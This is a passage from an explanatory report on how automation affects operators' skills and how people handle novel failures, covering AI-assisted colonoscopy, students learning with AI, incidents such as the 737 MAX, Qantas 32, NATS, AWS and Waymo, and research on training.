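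Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and a laboratory session is too short for years of skill to fade. The takeover results therefore mainly concern people's awareness of the system's current state. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, call the findings on partially automated cars mixed, though they describe some earlier studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on.

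### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

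The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

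Something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

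The results for examinations with AI strengthen the case for this caution. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI helps that much, the assisted rate should have been higher than the earlier one. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the adjustment for age and sex would account for only some of that difference. Or the doctors may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, and it only partly made up for this.

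The decline also varied widely between centres. At the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 points, but the researchers acknowledge that an unusually good three months would probably have been followed by a worse three months anyway. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at about six per hundred examinations.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their skill instead of losing it. With AI watching for polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing every part of the bowel wall. The stable figure for advanced adenomas is compatible with this, but the study did not measure where the doctors put their effort. In a reply printed with the letter, three members of the Polish team call their work hypothesis-generating and ask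 for better trials.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence against such erosion. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, reports that the improvement in detection lasted even when doctors worked without the AI. But it also reports that doctors without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it, which it attributes to the AI drawing attention to trivial growths. If so, the doctors kept their unaided skill, and the problem arose while they were using the AI.

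Even if AI did cause the Polish decline, the study provides little evidence about structural understanding. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less actively, since habits of attention can change much faster than knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI.

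### People who learn with AI from the start

Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies to people who never learn the work without automation. Two recent experiments tested what happens to learning when an AI model does part of the task.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of full answers. They did even better on the practice problems and about as well as the students without AI on the exam, so the harm depended on how the AI helped.

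Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some programmers in the AI group did learn well, particularly those who asked the assistant for explanations, but they may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

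The second experiment comes closest to measuring structural understanding, because the quiz tested whether people grasped the library's concepts, could read code that used it and could find errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, so that syntax errors would not affect the scores. Like an operations team, the programmers who delegated the work would later have to repair code they did not fully understand. But the quiz came minutes after a short task. Over months of work, people might catch up by using the same library repeatedly, or fall further behind by delegating every time.

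Neither experiment shows that established experts lose structural understanding. The Hull trainees who understood the simulated spacecraft cabin diagnosed faults almost as fast after eight months without practice. This is a small reason to doubt that experts lose such understanding, though only seven of those trainees returned for the test. The evidence is stronger that automation can keep people from developing understanding than that it destroys what they already have. A company could therefore see little change for years, until the people who built the system or once ran it by hand leave.

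### Can a runbook replace lost understanding?

When a fault is familiar, a runbook can often substitute for understanding the system, because operators can apply its author's reasoning without working through it themselves. A team with good runbooks might keep its repair times low even after everyone who understands the system has left, just as Hatano and Inagaki's gardener can grow healthy flowers by following a prescription.

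That success also makes the loss hard to see. Suppose a team's automation clears most database alarms and its runbooks cover the rest. New engineers follow the runbooks correctly for three years, and every incident report looks good. Then a change to the storage system makes one of the steps dangerous. The engineers who wrote the step would have seen the conflict, but they have left, and nobody on the current team knows what the step was for. Repair times could not have revealed this weakness, because the earlier incidents did not require the missing knowledge.

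Bainbridge noted that procedures can't cover every possibility, so employers expect operators to notice the gaps and fill them. She called it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence". She also observed that someone who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking the problem through. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her point to training, design and automation. It argues that specialists treat variation in how people work as a liability to control, although their own solutions would rarely work without it.

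A runbook can partly make up for some of the knowledge operators lose by working beside automation. It can begin with a quick check of valve positions, recent changes and which controllers are still working, so that an operator who has not been following events can catch up. It can also preserve some understanding of the system's structure by recording why each step exists, but operators can reason from those explanations in an emergency only if they have read and used them beforehand. A runbook can't, however, give operators the timing needed to steady a swinging process.

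### The case for accepting some loss of skill

Defenders of automation can accept that it erodes operators' skills and still argue that it is worth the loss. Automation may prevent more accidents than the lost skill causes, because operators need their weakened skills less often.

Suppose a plant without automation has 100 dangerous situations a year and its operators mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. Automation then resolves 90 of the situations and leaves ten to the operators. If they now mishandle 20% of those, the plant has two accidents a year instead of five, even though its operators are four times as likely to mishandle each situation they face. Their failure rate would have to reach 50% before the plant had as many accidents as it did without automation.

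This calculation leaves out accidents that the automation causes. It also treats every accident as equally bad, although a rare failure that nobody can handle may do more damage than several ordinary ones. The remaining cases are likely to be the hardest, so part of the rise from 5% to 20% would have happened even with no loss of skill, which makes automation look better.

Whether doctors find more adenomas in colonoscopies after AI is introduced depends partly on how often they use it. If their unaided detection rate falls by six percentage points, and AI adds 8.1 points to that lower rate, they find more than before only if they use AI in at least 74% of examinations (6.0 ÷ 8.1 = 0.74). If AI adds the 8.1 points to their original rate, 43% is enough. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the first assumption may be closer to the truth, because doctors in the trials' comparison groups may also have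 been affected by using AI on other days. Both calculations combine results from different studies, and adenoma counts do not measure how many cancers the examinations prevented.

The reply is strongest where the automated system has a safe state. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, because the operator then doesn't have to take over. The reply is weaker for an aircraft in flight, whose crew must keep flying after the automation fails. A favourable overall record supports using the automation but doesn't justify neglecting the operators' skills. In the example, if practice halved the operators' failure rate, the plant could avoid one of its two remaining accidents while keeping all the benefit of automation.

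## What happened in real failures that the procedures did not fit?

Experiments usually vary one thing at a time, but in a real failure the operators' knowledge, the written procedures, the time available and the people available to help all affect the outcome together. Reports by official investigators and the companies involved describe how these factors combined, although a company's concern for its reputation may affect what it reports.

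### Two crews with the same fault

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly before Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and before Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed the following March, killing 157.

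Pilots already had a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which included using cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This also stops MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded airlines that emergency procedures for such situations existed (Fortune, 2018). But the checklist described a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts while the pilots also had to deal with other warnings.

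According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would deal with a malfunction of the plane's automated flight-control system within three seconds. Boeing had never simulated repeated activations of the system, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

The same aircraft had developed the fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. FlightGlobal reports that mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor, which was misaligned. At take-off the control column began to shake, a stall warning, and the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down. The crew followed the checklists for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabiliser, used the cut-out switches and regained control. They knew about the new sensor, and the investigators thought this may have helped. But Boeing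 had not told pilots about MCAS, so the crew presumably did not know why the nose kept dropping. The checklist worked without the crew having a full diagnosis, much as symptom-based procedures do in a nuclear plant.

They flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. But the investigators found that the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the runaway stabiliser checklist, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew therefore lacked the information they most needed.

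On the next flight, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the first officer took four minutes to find a checklist because he did not know the steps he should have memorised. The pilots were handling several alerts and frequent calls from air traffic control, and they never used the cut-out switches. The investigators noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in training. So the crash involved both poor knowledge of procedures and difficulty recognising which procedure applied.

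The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was concerned that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as the aircraft's safety assessments assumed. Official guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions but gave no clear instruction to consider several alerts at once. Boeing's earlier reminder to airlines about the checklist did not prevent the second accident, the Ethiopian crash.

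### Qantas flight 32

Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. Four minutes later, its pilots heard two bangs. A turbine disc had burst in one of the plane's four engines. The fragments damaged about 650 wires, pierced a fuel tank and disabled parts of the hydraulics, brakes and flight controls. The official account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842* (2013).

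An A380 displays faults on a screen along with the steps for dealing with them. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings on flight QF32. The crew had procedures for many of the individual faults, but none for all of them occurring together.

The crew considered returning immediately, climbing or circling. Because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, they chose to circle within 56 kilometres of the airport while they worked through the procedures. The procedures took about 50 minutes, and the crew kept reviewing their decision. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel streaming from it.

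According to the ATSB, this crew first completed the procedures and then assessed which systems still functioned. People often say instead that the crew put the list of failures aside and asked what still worked. The pilots did use judgement along the way, declining to start any further fuel transfers because they were not sure that the fuel system was intact. A pilot who treated each fuel message separately might have pumped fuel towards a damaged tank.

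The crew then had to work out whether the runway was long enough. Their landing software was hard to run with so many failures, but they eventually got a usable answer. They tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding pattern and again each time they changed its configuration for landing. They landed an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst and stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway.

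On the ground, another engine would not shut down, fuel was leaking on the same side, and one set of brakes had reached 900°C. The crew decided against an immediate evacuation down the slides and waited for stairs on the other side of the aircraft, with cabin crew standing by to release the slides if necessary. The first passengers left about 50 minutes after landing. Firefighters eventually stopped the engine by pumping foam into it, and nobody aboard reported an injury.

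The ATSB concluded that the crew managed the event competently and followed standard procedures. The flight is therefore poor evidence that checklists hinder pilots, but it shows how much checklists leave pilots to decide. The crew also had unusual help from two extra captains, who were in the cockpit for a training exercise.

### Two computers and one flight plan

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, a computer at NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which share the code DVL. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. The computer stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid sending false information to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan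 and also stopped, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

When NATS's flight planning system failed, staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the computer's rate of about 800 an hour in busy periods (Civil Aviation Authority, *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*, 2024). Controllers also had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed. NATS limited the number of aircraft to keep flying safe.

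NATS has four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers are always on site and cover dozens of systems. Those at levels 2 and 3 know fewer systems in more depth, and level 4 is the manufacturer.

| Time | Step in the response |
|---|---|
| 8.32 | Both computers stop. |
| 8.59 | Level 1 engineers try to restart the software. |
| 9.06 | They contact a level 2 engineer, who helps remotely. |
| 10.12 | The initial steps have failed, so the level 2 engineer agrees to come in for a full restart. |
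| 11.00 | The first limits on flights take effect. |
| 11.47 | The level 2 engineer arrives. |
| 11.53 | The team contacts the level 3 engineer. |
| 12.39 | The level 3 engineer calls the manufacturer. |
| 12.58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the message that is causing the failure. |
| 14.27 | Automatic processing resumes. |
| 18.03 | The last limits on flights end. |

The restarts could not have worked, because the messaging system sent the troublesome flight plan again each time the failed computer reconnected. Staff had correctly followed a standard procedure to pause messages to the computer, but the pause affected only new messages, and the flight plan was already in a different queue. Because of the pause, the engineers believed that no messages were getting through, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

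The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had built both the messaging system and the flight-plan computer and knew how they worked together. It told NATS how to restore the service by moving the waiting messages into a separate queue, before anyone knew what was wrong with the flight plan.

This is strong evidence that structural understanding can resolve a novel failure, but the understanding that resolved this one was very specific. NATS's engineers knew each system well but lacked a fact about how the systems connected. NATS acknowledged that complex faults often lie at such connections, while its documents and expertise focus on individual systems.

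The failure caused no safety incidents, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others. The CAA's panel put the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### A recovery stage with no procedure

Late in the evening of 19 October 2025, automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS) erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, one of the company's databases, in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that three copies of a program keep these addresses up to date. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to. They located the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

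The next failure was in the program that manages the physical servers on which customers rent virtual computers. The program must keep renewing a temporary claim, called a lease, on each server. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out during the outage. When the database returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that its attempts expired before it could complete them. It put them back in the queue and stopped making progress. AWS says there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this.

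A working program can get stuck processing requests that have already expired. Suppose it can process 100 requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 arrive together. The program completes 1,000 before the other 4,000 expire. Replacements for those 4,000 join the back of the queue. If the program has to process the expired requests first, that takes 40 minutes, and by then the replacements have expired too. But if somebody empties the queue and admits 1,000 requests every ten minutes, the program can finish the remaining 4,000 in another 40 minutes.

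AWS's engineers did something similar. After trying several other measures, they began at 4.14 a.m. to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5.28 the program had a lease on every server. The engineers had no runbook for the situation, but both actions were familiar ones that operations engineers use against many kinds of fault. AWS does not describe the measures that failed, so outsiders can't tell how much the engineers relied on understanding and how much on trial and error.

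The repair released a backlog into the next system, which connects newly started virtual computers to the network. Some computers came into service before their connections worked, so automatic health checks repeatedly marked healthy equipment as failing and removed it from service. At 9.36 a.m. engineers resolved the connection errors by switching off the automation that moved traffic away from an apparently failing group of data centres.

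With this improvised fix, the engineers accepted less protection against one fault in order to cure another. Until they switched the automation back on at 2.09 p.m., it could not have protected customers if a group of data centres had really failed. AWS does not report any such failure, but a person who copied the fix in a different outage could make that outage much worse.

AWS later switched off its address automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and said it would build tests of the lease recovery process. Those tests should help if leases expire on this scale again.

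### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). It also put out traffic lights at major junctions. The driverless taxi company Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation that its choice is safe. Remote employees answer these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

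Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But requests for confirmation came in so fast that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of the street. The count of successful crossings doesn't show how many cars stalled or for how long.

A modest staff shortage can cause long delays. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Hiring faster or better-informed staff would help only if it raised the number of answers per minute above the number of requests.

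Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reports that Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller incidents. Those incidents were a poor test because a few cars can send requests for help at the same time without creating a long queue. During the power cut, cars across the city sent requests at once.

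Stopping may be a safe state for a single car but not for a fleet on crowded streets. SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports from a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo acknowledged that it had also been slow to answer its hotline for emergency crews.

Cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually managed the cars as a fleet, telling them to pull over and park, then returning them to depots in waves. Waymo later began an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can make more decisions without remote staff.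 This reduces the queue of requests to staff but also removes a human check, which could do harm if a car makes the wrong decision.

### Novelty, time, expertise and safe states

| Case | Grade of novelty | Time available | Access to expertise | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Known type of fault in an unfamiliar form | Minutes | Two pilots, without the previous crew's information | None until landing, though switches could stop the automation |
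| Qantas 32 | Unforeseen combination | More than an hour, while the aircraft stayed controllable | Five pilots in the cockpit | None until landing |
| NATS | Unforeseen combination that also stopped the backup | Four hours of stored data, with declining accuracy | The manufacturer, by phone | Fewer flights, at great cost |
| AWS | Unforeseen combination | No fixed limit, but customers were losing service | Engineering teams, from the start | Partial, since existing virtual computers kept running |
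| Waymo | Known fault on an unfamiliar scale | Often very little before a stopped car blocked others | Remote staff with a long queue | Stopping, if the car was out of the way |

In these cases, how novel the failure was doesn't predict how badly it ended. Lion Air's pilots had a written remedy that another crew had just used, while the Qantas pilots had to combine dozens of procedures on a badly damaged aircraft. Time probably explains much of the difference. Reasoning from a mental model is slow, and the Qantas crew could do it because their aircraft would keep flying while they thought. The Lion Air crew had to keep counteracting the automation. Using the cut-out switches would have removed the immediate danger and given them more time.

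A safe state also makes improvisation less dangerous. NATS's engineers could try one restart after another because controllers had already reduced the traffic, so a wrong attempt lost time but did not lead to deaths. This is a reason to teach operators how to stabilise a system before they look for the cause, although some systems have no obvious way to do this.

Understanding the system mattered in several cases, but people had to understand different things in each. The Qantas pilots reasoned about fuel tanks, NATS needed to know how two queues interacted, and AWS's engineers had to recover a program that was stuck because of its own backlog.

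### When should an operator pass the problem on?

NATS staff followed their escalation protocol, and the company lists this among the positive outcomes of its investigation. The investigation also found that the protocol gave little guidance on timing. Without time limits, engineers escalate when they think they are running out of options, so the decision depends on their guess about how long a repair will take, which is least reliable in a novel failure. NATS recommended guidance on when to call a supplier, based on elapsed time or other criteria.

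If NATS had allowed level 2 and level 3 an hour each after first contact, the team would have contacted the level 3 engineer at 10.06 and the manufacturer at 11.06, about an hour and a half earlier than it did. If the remaining work had taken as long as it actually did, automatic processing would have resumed at 12.54, shortly before NATS imposed its strictest limits at 13.00. Airlines would still have faced several hours of disruption.

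This estimate may be optimistic. The manufacturer told the CAA's panel that NATS's earlier work had helped rule out several causes, so the manufacturer might have needed longer if NATS had called sooner. NATS also warned that briefing a supplier can distract engineers from the repair. Similarly, the Qantas crew had time to acknowledge the airline's message about the failures but not to answer it.

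NATS estimated that keeping expert (level 2) engineers on site at both its centres at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. To cover that cost, the extra staff would have to prevent a failure as costly as this one every four to nine years. They might not have prevented this one, because the level 2 engineer did not know about the queue either. The CAA's panel thought the year-round cost might not be justified, but saw a case for more cover in busy periods.

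Some of the delay came from how NATS made decisions. Several managers shared responsibility, and nobody oversaw the whole incident. NATS thought one person with an overall view might have escalated faster, but cautioned that one person can also lose track of a complex incident.

Waymo had the opposite problem, because its cars could request help immediately but sent too many requests for the available staff. An escalation protocol depends on the next person having both the time and the knowledge to respond. A team can test this by asking what would happen if every operator followed the protocol on the same day. Grouping similar requests would let a supervisor make one decision for many cars, but a decision that suits most junctions could be dangerous at a few.

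Operators also need to pass information to the people who take over from them. The first Lion Air crew solved the problem in the air, but a full written account might have led mechanics to find the faulty sensor. An escalation protocol could require operators to report a fault they have overcome, especially when they needed an emergency procedure to do it.

### What these cases cannot show

Readers of an incident report judge the crew's decisions already knowing the outcome. The Qantas crew circled for about 50 minutes with a damaged wing, and investigators later found that there had been a brief fire inside a fuel tank. Because the fire went out, the crew's patience looks wise. If it had spread, the same decision might look like a fatal over-reliance on checklists, which is how some people see Swissair 111.

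Hindsight also makes design flaws look obvious. Frequentis Comsoft agreed with the CAA's panel that, looking back, the designers should have stopped the backup from receiving data that had just halted the main computer. But the backup was mainly meant to protect against hardware and connection failures, and the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this one stopped it.

The explanation of a failure can change after the investigation. In July 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS disclosed that the 2018 version of the software contained a check that would have sent the plan to staff for manual handling. The manufacturer left it out when rewriting the software in 2021, and NATS had not known the check existed. Readers of the earlier reports could reasonably have concluded that the system had been vulnerable since 2018.

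A company's report on its own failure reflects what the company thinks matters. NATS called its lack of an up-to-date map of its systems a minor finding, while the CAA's panel considered it major. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that AWS's summary did not address why the recovery took so long. It also cites a press claim that AWS had lost experienced staff who knew its systems. Such a loss would fit Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators, but AWS's summary contains no evidence for or against the claim.

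Successful improvisation seldom produces a public report. NATS runs about 270 systems and resolves unexpected problems daily, yet only two events in 2023 caused delays. AWS commits to publishing summaries of failures with broad and significant effects on customers, but that commitment doesn't cover problems that engineers contain early. The first Lion Air crew's success became widely known only because the next flight crashed. Published cases therefore can't show how often operators handle novel failures well. They also exclude improvised actions that did too little harm to prompt an investigation.

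Finally, cases rarely have a comparison group. The two Lion Air flights come closest, since different crews met the same fault in the same aircraft. But the first crew knew about the new sensor, and the crews may have differed in skill, so we can't tell from two flights which difference mattered. To find out whether understanding the aircraft would have saved the second crew, researchers would have to take many crews, teach only some of them how the system worked, and then put them all through the same failure in a simulator.

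## What training prepares people for failures they have not seen?

The two Lion Air crews differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what would have helped the second crew. In 2018 the Dutch group that had surprised airline pilots with a stall published a better-controlled study. Twenty pilots practised the same kinds of failure, each in one of two ways, and then all faced the same unfamiliar emergency in a simulator.

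### Varied and unpredictable practice

The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propeller engines, a type most of them hardly knew. If one engine fails, the other turns the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll, but both need fast-moving air to work. Below about 80 knots, the rudder and ailerons are too weak to counter a working engine at high power. A pilot who feels the controls weaken at low speed may want to add power, which makes the roll worse.

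Practice consisted of 14 short runs with a failed engine or a failed rudder, about 30 minutes of flying in all. Ten pilots worked through one kind of failure at a time, and the researchers told them in advance what would fail and how to respond. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the kinds of failure and varied the timing, side and wind. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After a first attempt, they learned what had failed and how to handle it, and then they tried a second version of the failure.

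In the test, the right engine lost more than half its power during take-off from a different airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised with both faults together or landed with a failed engine. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with fixed practice. Of the other eight in the fixed group, four landed somewhere else and four lost control.

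Three pilots in the fixed group responded to fading roll control by adding power. As the speed fell to 80 knots near the end of the flight, the fixed group averaged 56% of full power on the good engine, and the varied group averaged 19%. The varied group did not identify the engine failure any faster, but they found the events easier to understand. Half an hour of flying seems to have given them a structural understanding of how power, speed and control affect each other.

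The researchers checked whether the varied group might have been better at coping with surprises in general. Before the main test, every pilot flew a take-off in which the airspeed reading drifted from the true speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the fixed group took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. A steering task before and after the practice also showed no difference in handling skill between the groups. The airspeed result also suggests a limit to the method, since unpredictable practice with engines and rudders gave no clear advantage with a faulty instrument.

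The experiment can't show which part of the varied practice helped. The pilots met failures in mixed order, did not know what was coming and had to attempt a response before getting an explanation. The researchers also asked them to speed up halfway through some runs so they could feel how speed restores control, and this may account for much of the benefit. The groups were small, and the researchers moved a few pilots between them to balance experience. Chance alone is unlikely to explain nine landings against two, but the test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until a pilot's next training session.

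### Can practice be too varied?

In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability in the training*, Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022) taught 76 volunteers an online game in which they flew a spaceship while disarming mines. Each of the three kinds of mine required a different sequence of key presses. One group practised a single kind per session, another practised all three from the start, and a third moved gradually from one kind to several. Every group practised with the same number of mines.

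Immediately after training, the group with the least varied practice was slowest when the mines came in random order. It also made more mistakes on the first key press, which depends on picking the right sequence. The group with the most varied practice made the most mistakes on a new mine that needed a shortened version of a familiar sequence. Constant switching may have left these players less sure of each sequence and so less able to adapt it. An engineer who rehearses a different runbook every ten minutes might have the same trouble.

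The differences between the groups were modest and had disappeared a week later. The most varied group took no longer than the others to disarm the new mine. The researchers had expected the group whose practice became gradually more varied to do best, but it did not clearly beat both of the others on either test. Since every group had some training, the experiment can't show that too much variety is worse than no training, but it does give a reason to let people learn each procedure reasonably well before mixing them.

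There is also some doubt about why varied practice works. Suppose one operator has practised only with a tank that leaks five litres a minute, and another with leaks of two, four, six and eight. A new leak of seven litres a minute is within one litre of leaks the second operator has seen, but two litres from the only leak the first has seen. The second operator may do better without having learned any general principle. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice in visuomotor skill*, point out that much of the research on varied practice has neglected such differences in how similar the practised cases are to the new one.

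A leak of 20 litres a minute would be a harder test because it is far outside what either operator has practised. *The Role of Variability in Learning Generalization* reports that varied practice helped in two experiments on launching a projectile, but had no effect or a harmful one in three experiments that required people to extrapolate. These are simple hand-eye tasks, very different from diagnosing a fault. Still, the Dutch pilots' emergency was made up of failures they had practised, so their success doesn't show how far varied practice helps with failures outside the range practised.

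### Learning from mistakes

Most courses try to keep trainees from making mistakes, but in error management training, trainees are told to welcome them, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The trainer gives them basic information and difficult tasks, then leaves them to explore. Their mistakes show them where their mental models are wrong. Recovering from mistakes also gives them practice at staying calm and planning a different approach, which they rarely get from step-by-step instruction.

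*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that compared error training with other training methods. On tasks similar to those in training, error training had an advantage of 0.20 standard deviations. On tasks that required a new or changed method, the advantage was 0.80 standard deviations, which means that the average person with error training did better than roughly 79% of the comparison group. This difference closely matches the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise.

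Encouraging people to make errors seems to help beyond the benefit of exploration alone. Error training had an advantage of 0.58 over step-by-step instruction and 0.19 over exploration without that encouragement. During training, people did no better with this method and possibly slightly worse. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training* reports one experiment in which people taught to avoid errors performed better in practice but worse on novel tasks. A manager who judges courses only by the practice sessions might therefore cancel the more useful one.

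How well this applies to operators is uncertain. Of the 24 studies, 21 taught people to use software or search databases, and most of the participants were students. None measured performance on the job. The "new" tasks were new to the trainees, but someone who knew the program could have solved them. Mistakes did no damage in these studies, but using the same method on a live reactor would be reckless, so operators can use it only in a simulator or on a spare copy of the system.

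Trainees also have to be able to tell when they have made a mistake. The advantage was 0.56 where the task gave clear feedback and 0.19 where it did not, although the difference was not statistically significant. Feedback in operations is often poor. An engineer who restarts a server and sees the error messages stop may believe she has fixed a fault that would have cleared by itself. An instructor who knows the real cause can correct her, but has to do so without turning the exercise back into a set of instructions.

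Learning from other people's mistakes is safer than learning from one's own. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters read accounts of real incidents. Those who read about commanders' errors later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who read about successes. An operations team could do something similar by collecting reports of its wrong diagnoses as well as its successful repairs.

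### Reasons for the steps, and attempts before instruction

An easier change is to explain the reason for each step while teaching it. Cheung, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2019), in *Why Content and Cognition Matter*, randomly assigned 66 medical students to learn from one of three videos how to take fluid from the spine with a needle. One video showed only the steps, while the other two also explained the reasons for them, for example by describing the anatomy the needle passes through. Students who heard the reasons understood the concepts better, which was linked to better performance on a new variation of the task.

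That effect is indirect, which makes it weaker evidence than a plain difference in performance between the groups. In Morris's experiment, by contrast, a similar combination of principles and procedures did not improve diagnosis. The medical students' reasons were about the specific object they were putting the needle into. In a runbook, the closest equivalent would be a sentence beside each step giving the reason for it, such as "delete the logs because the database needs free space to restart".

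Another approach is to have people struggle with a problem before they learn the solution, as the Dutch pilots with varied practice did. In *Productive Failure as an Instructional Approach to Promote Future Learning* (2019), Steenhof, Woods and colleagues taught pharmacy students to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some students first tried to devise their own method, while others studied fellow students' common errors. In both runs of the experiment, the students who had tried to devise a method did better on a test that required them to learn something new to solve a problem.

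That ability matters to operators because people in a novel failure often have to learn while they work. When their procedures did not lead them to a leak, the nuclear crews got out drawings of the pipes, and NATS's engineers had to learn from the manufacturer how two queues interacted. A test of only what trainees already know would not measure this skill. But the pharmacy students did a classroom exercise about kidneys, with time to think and no alarms, so their results are weak evidence of what a control-room crew could learn during an emergency.

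### Routines for the first moments of surprise

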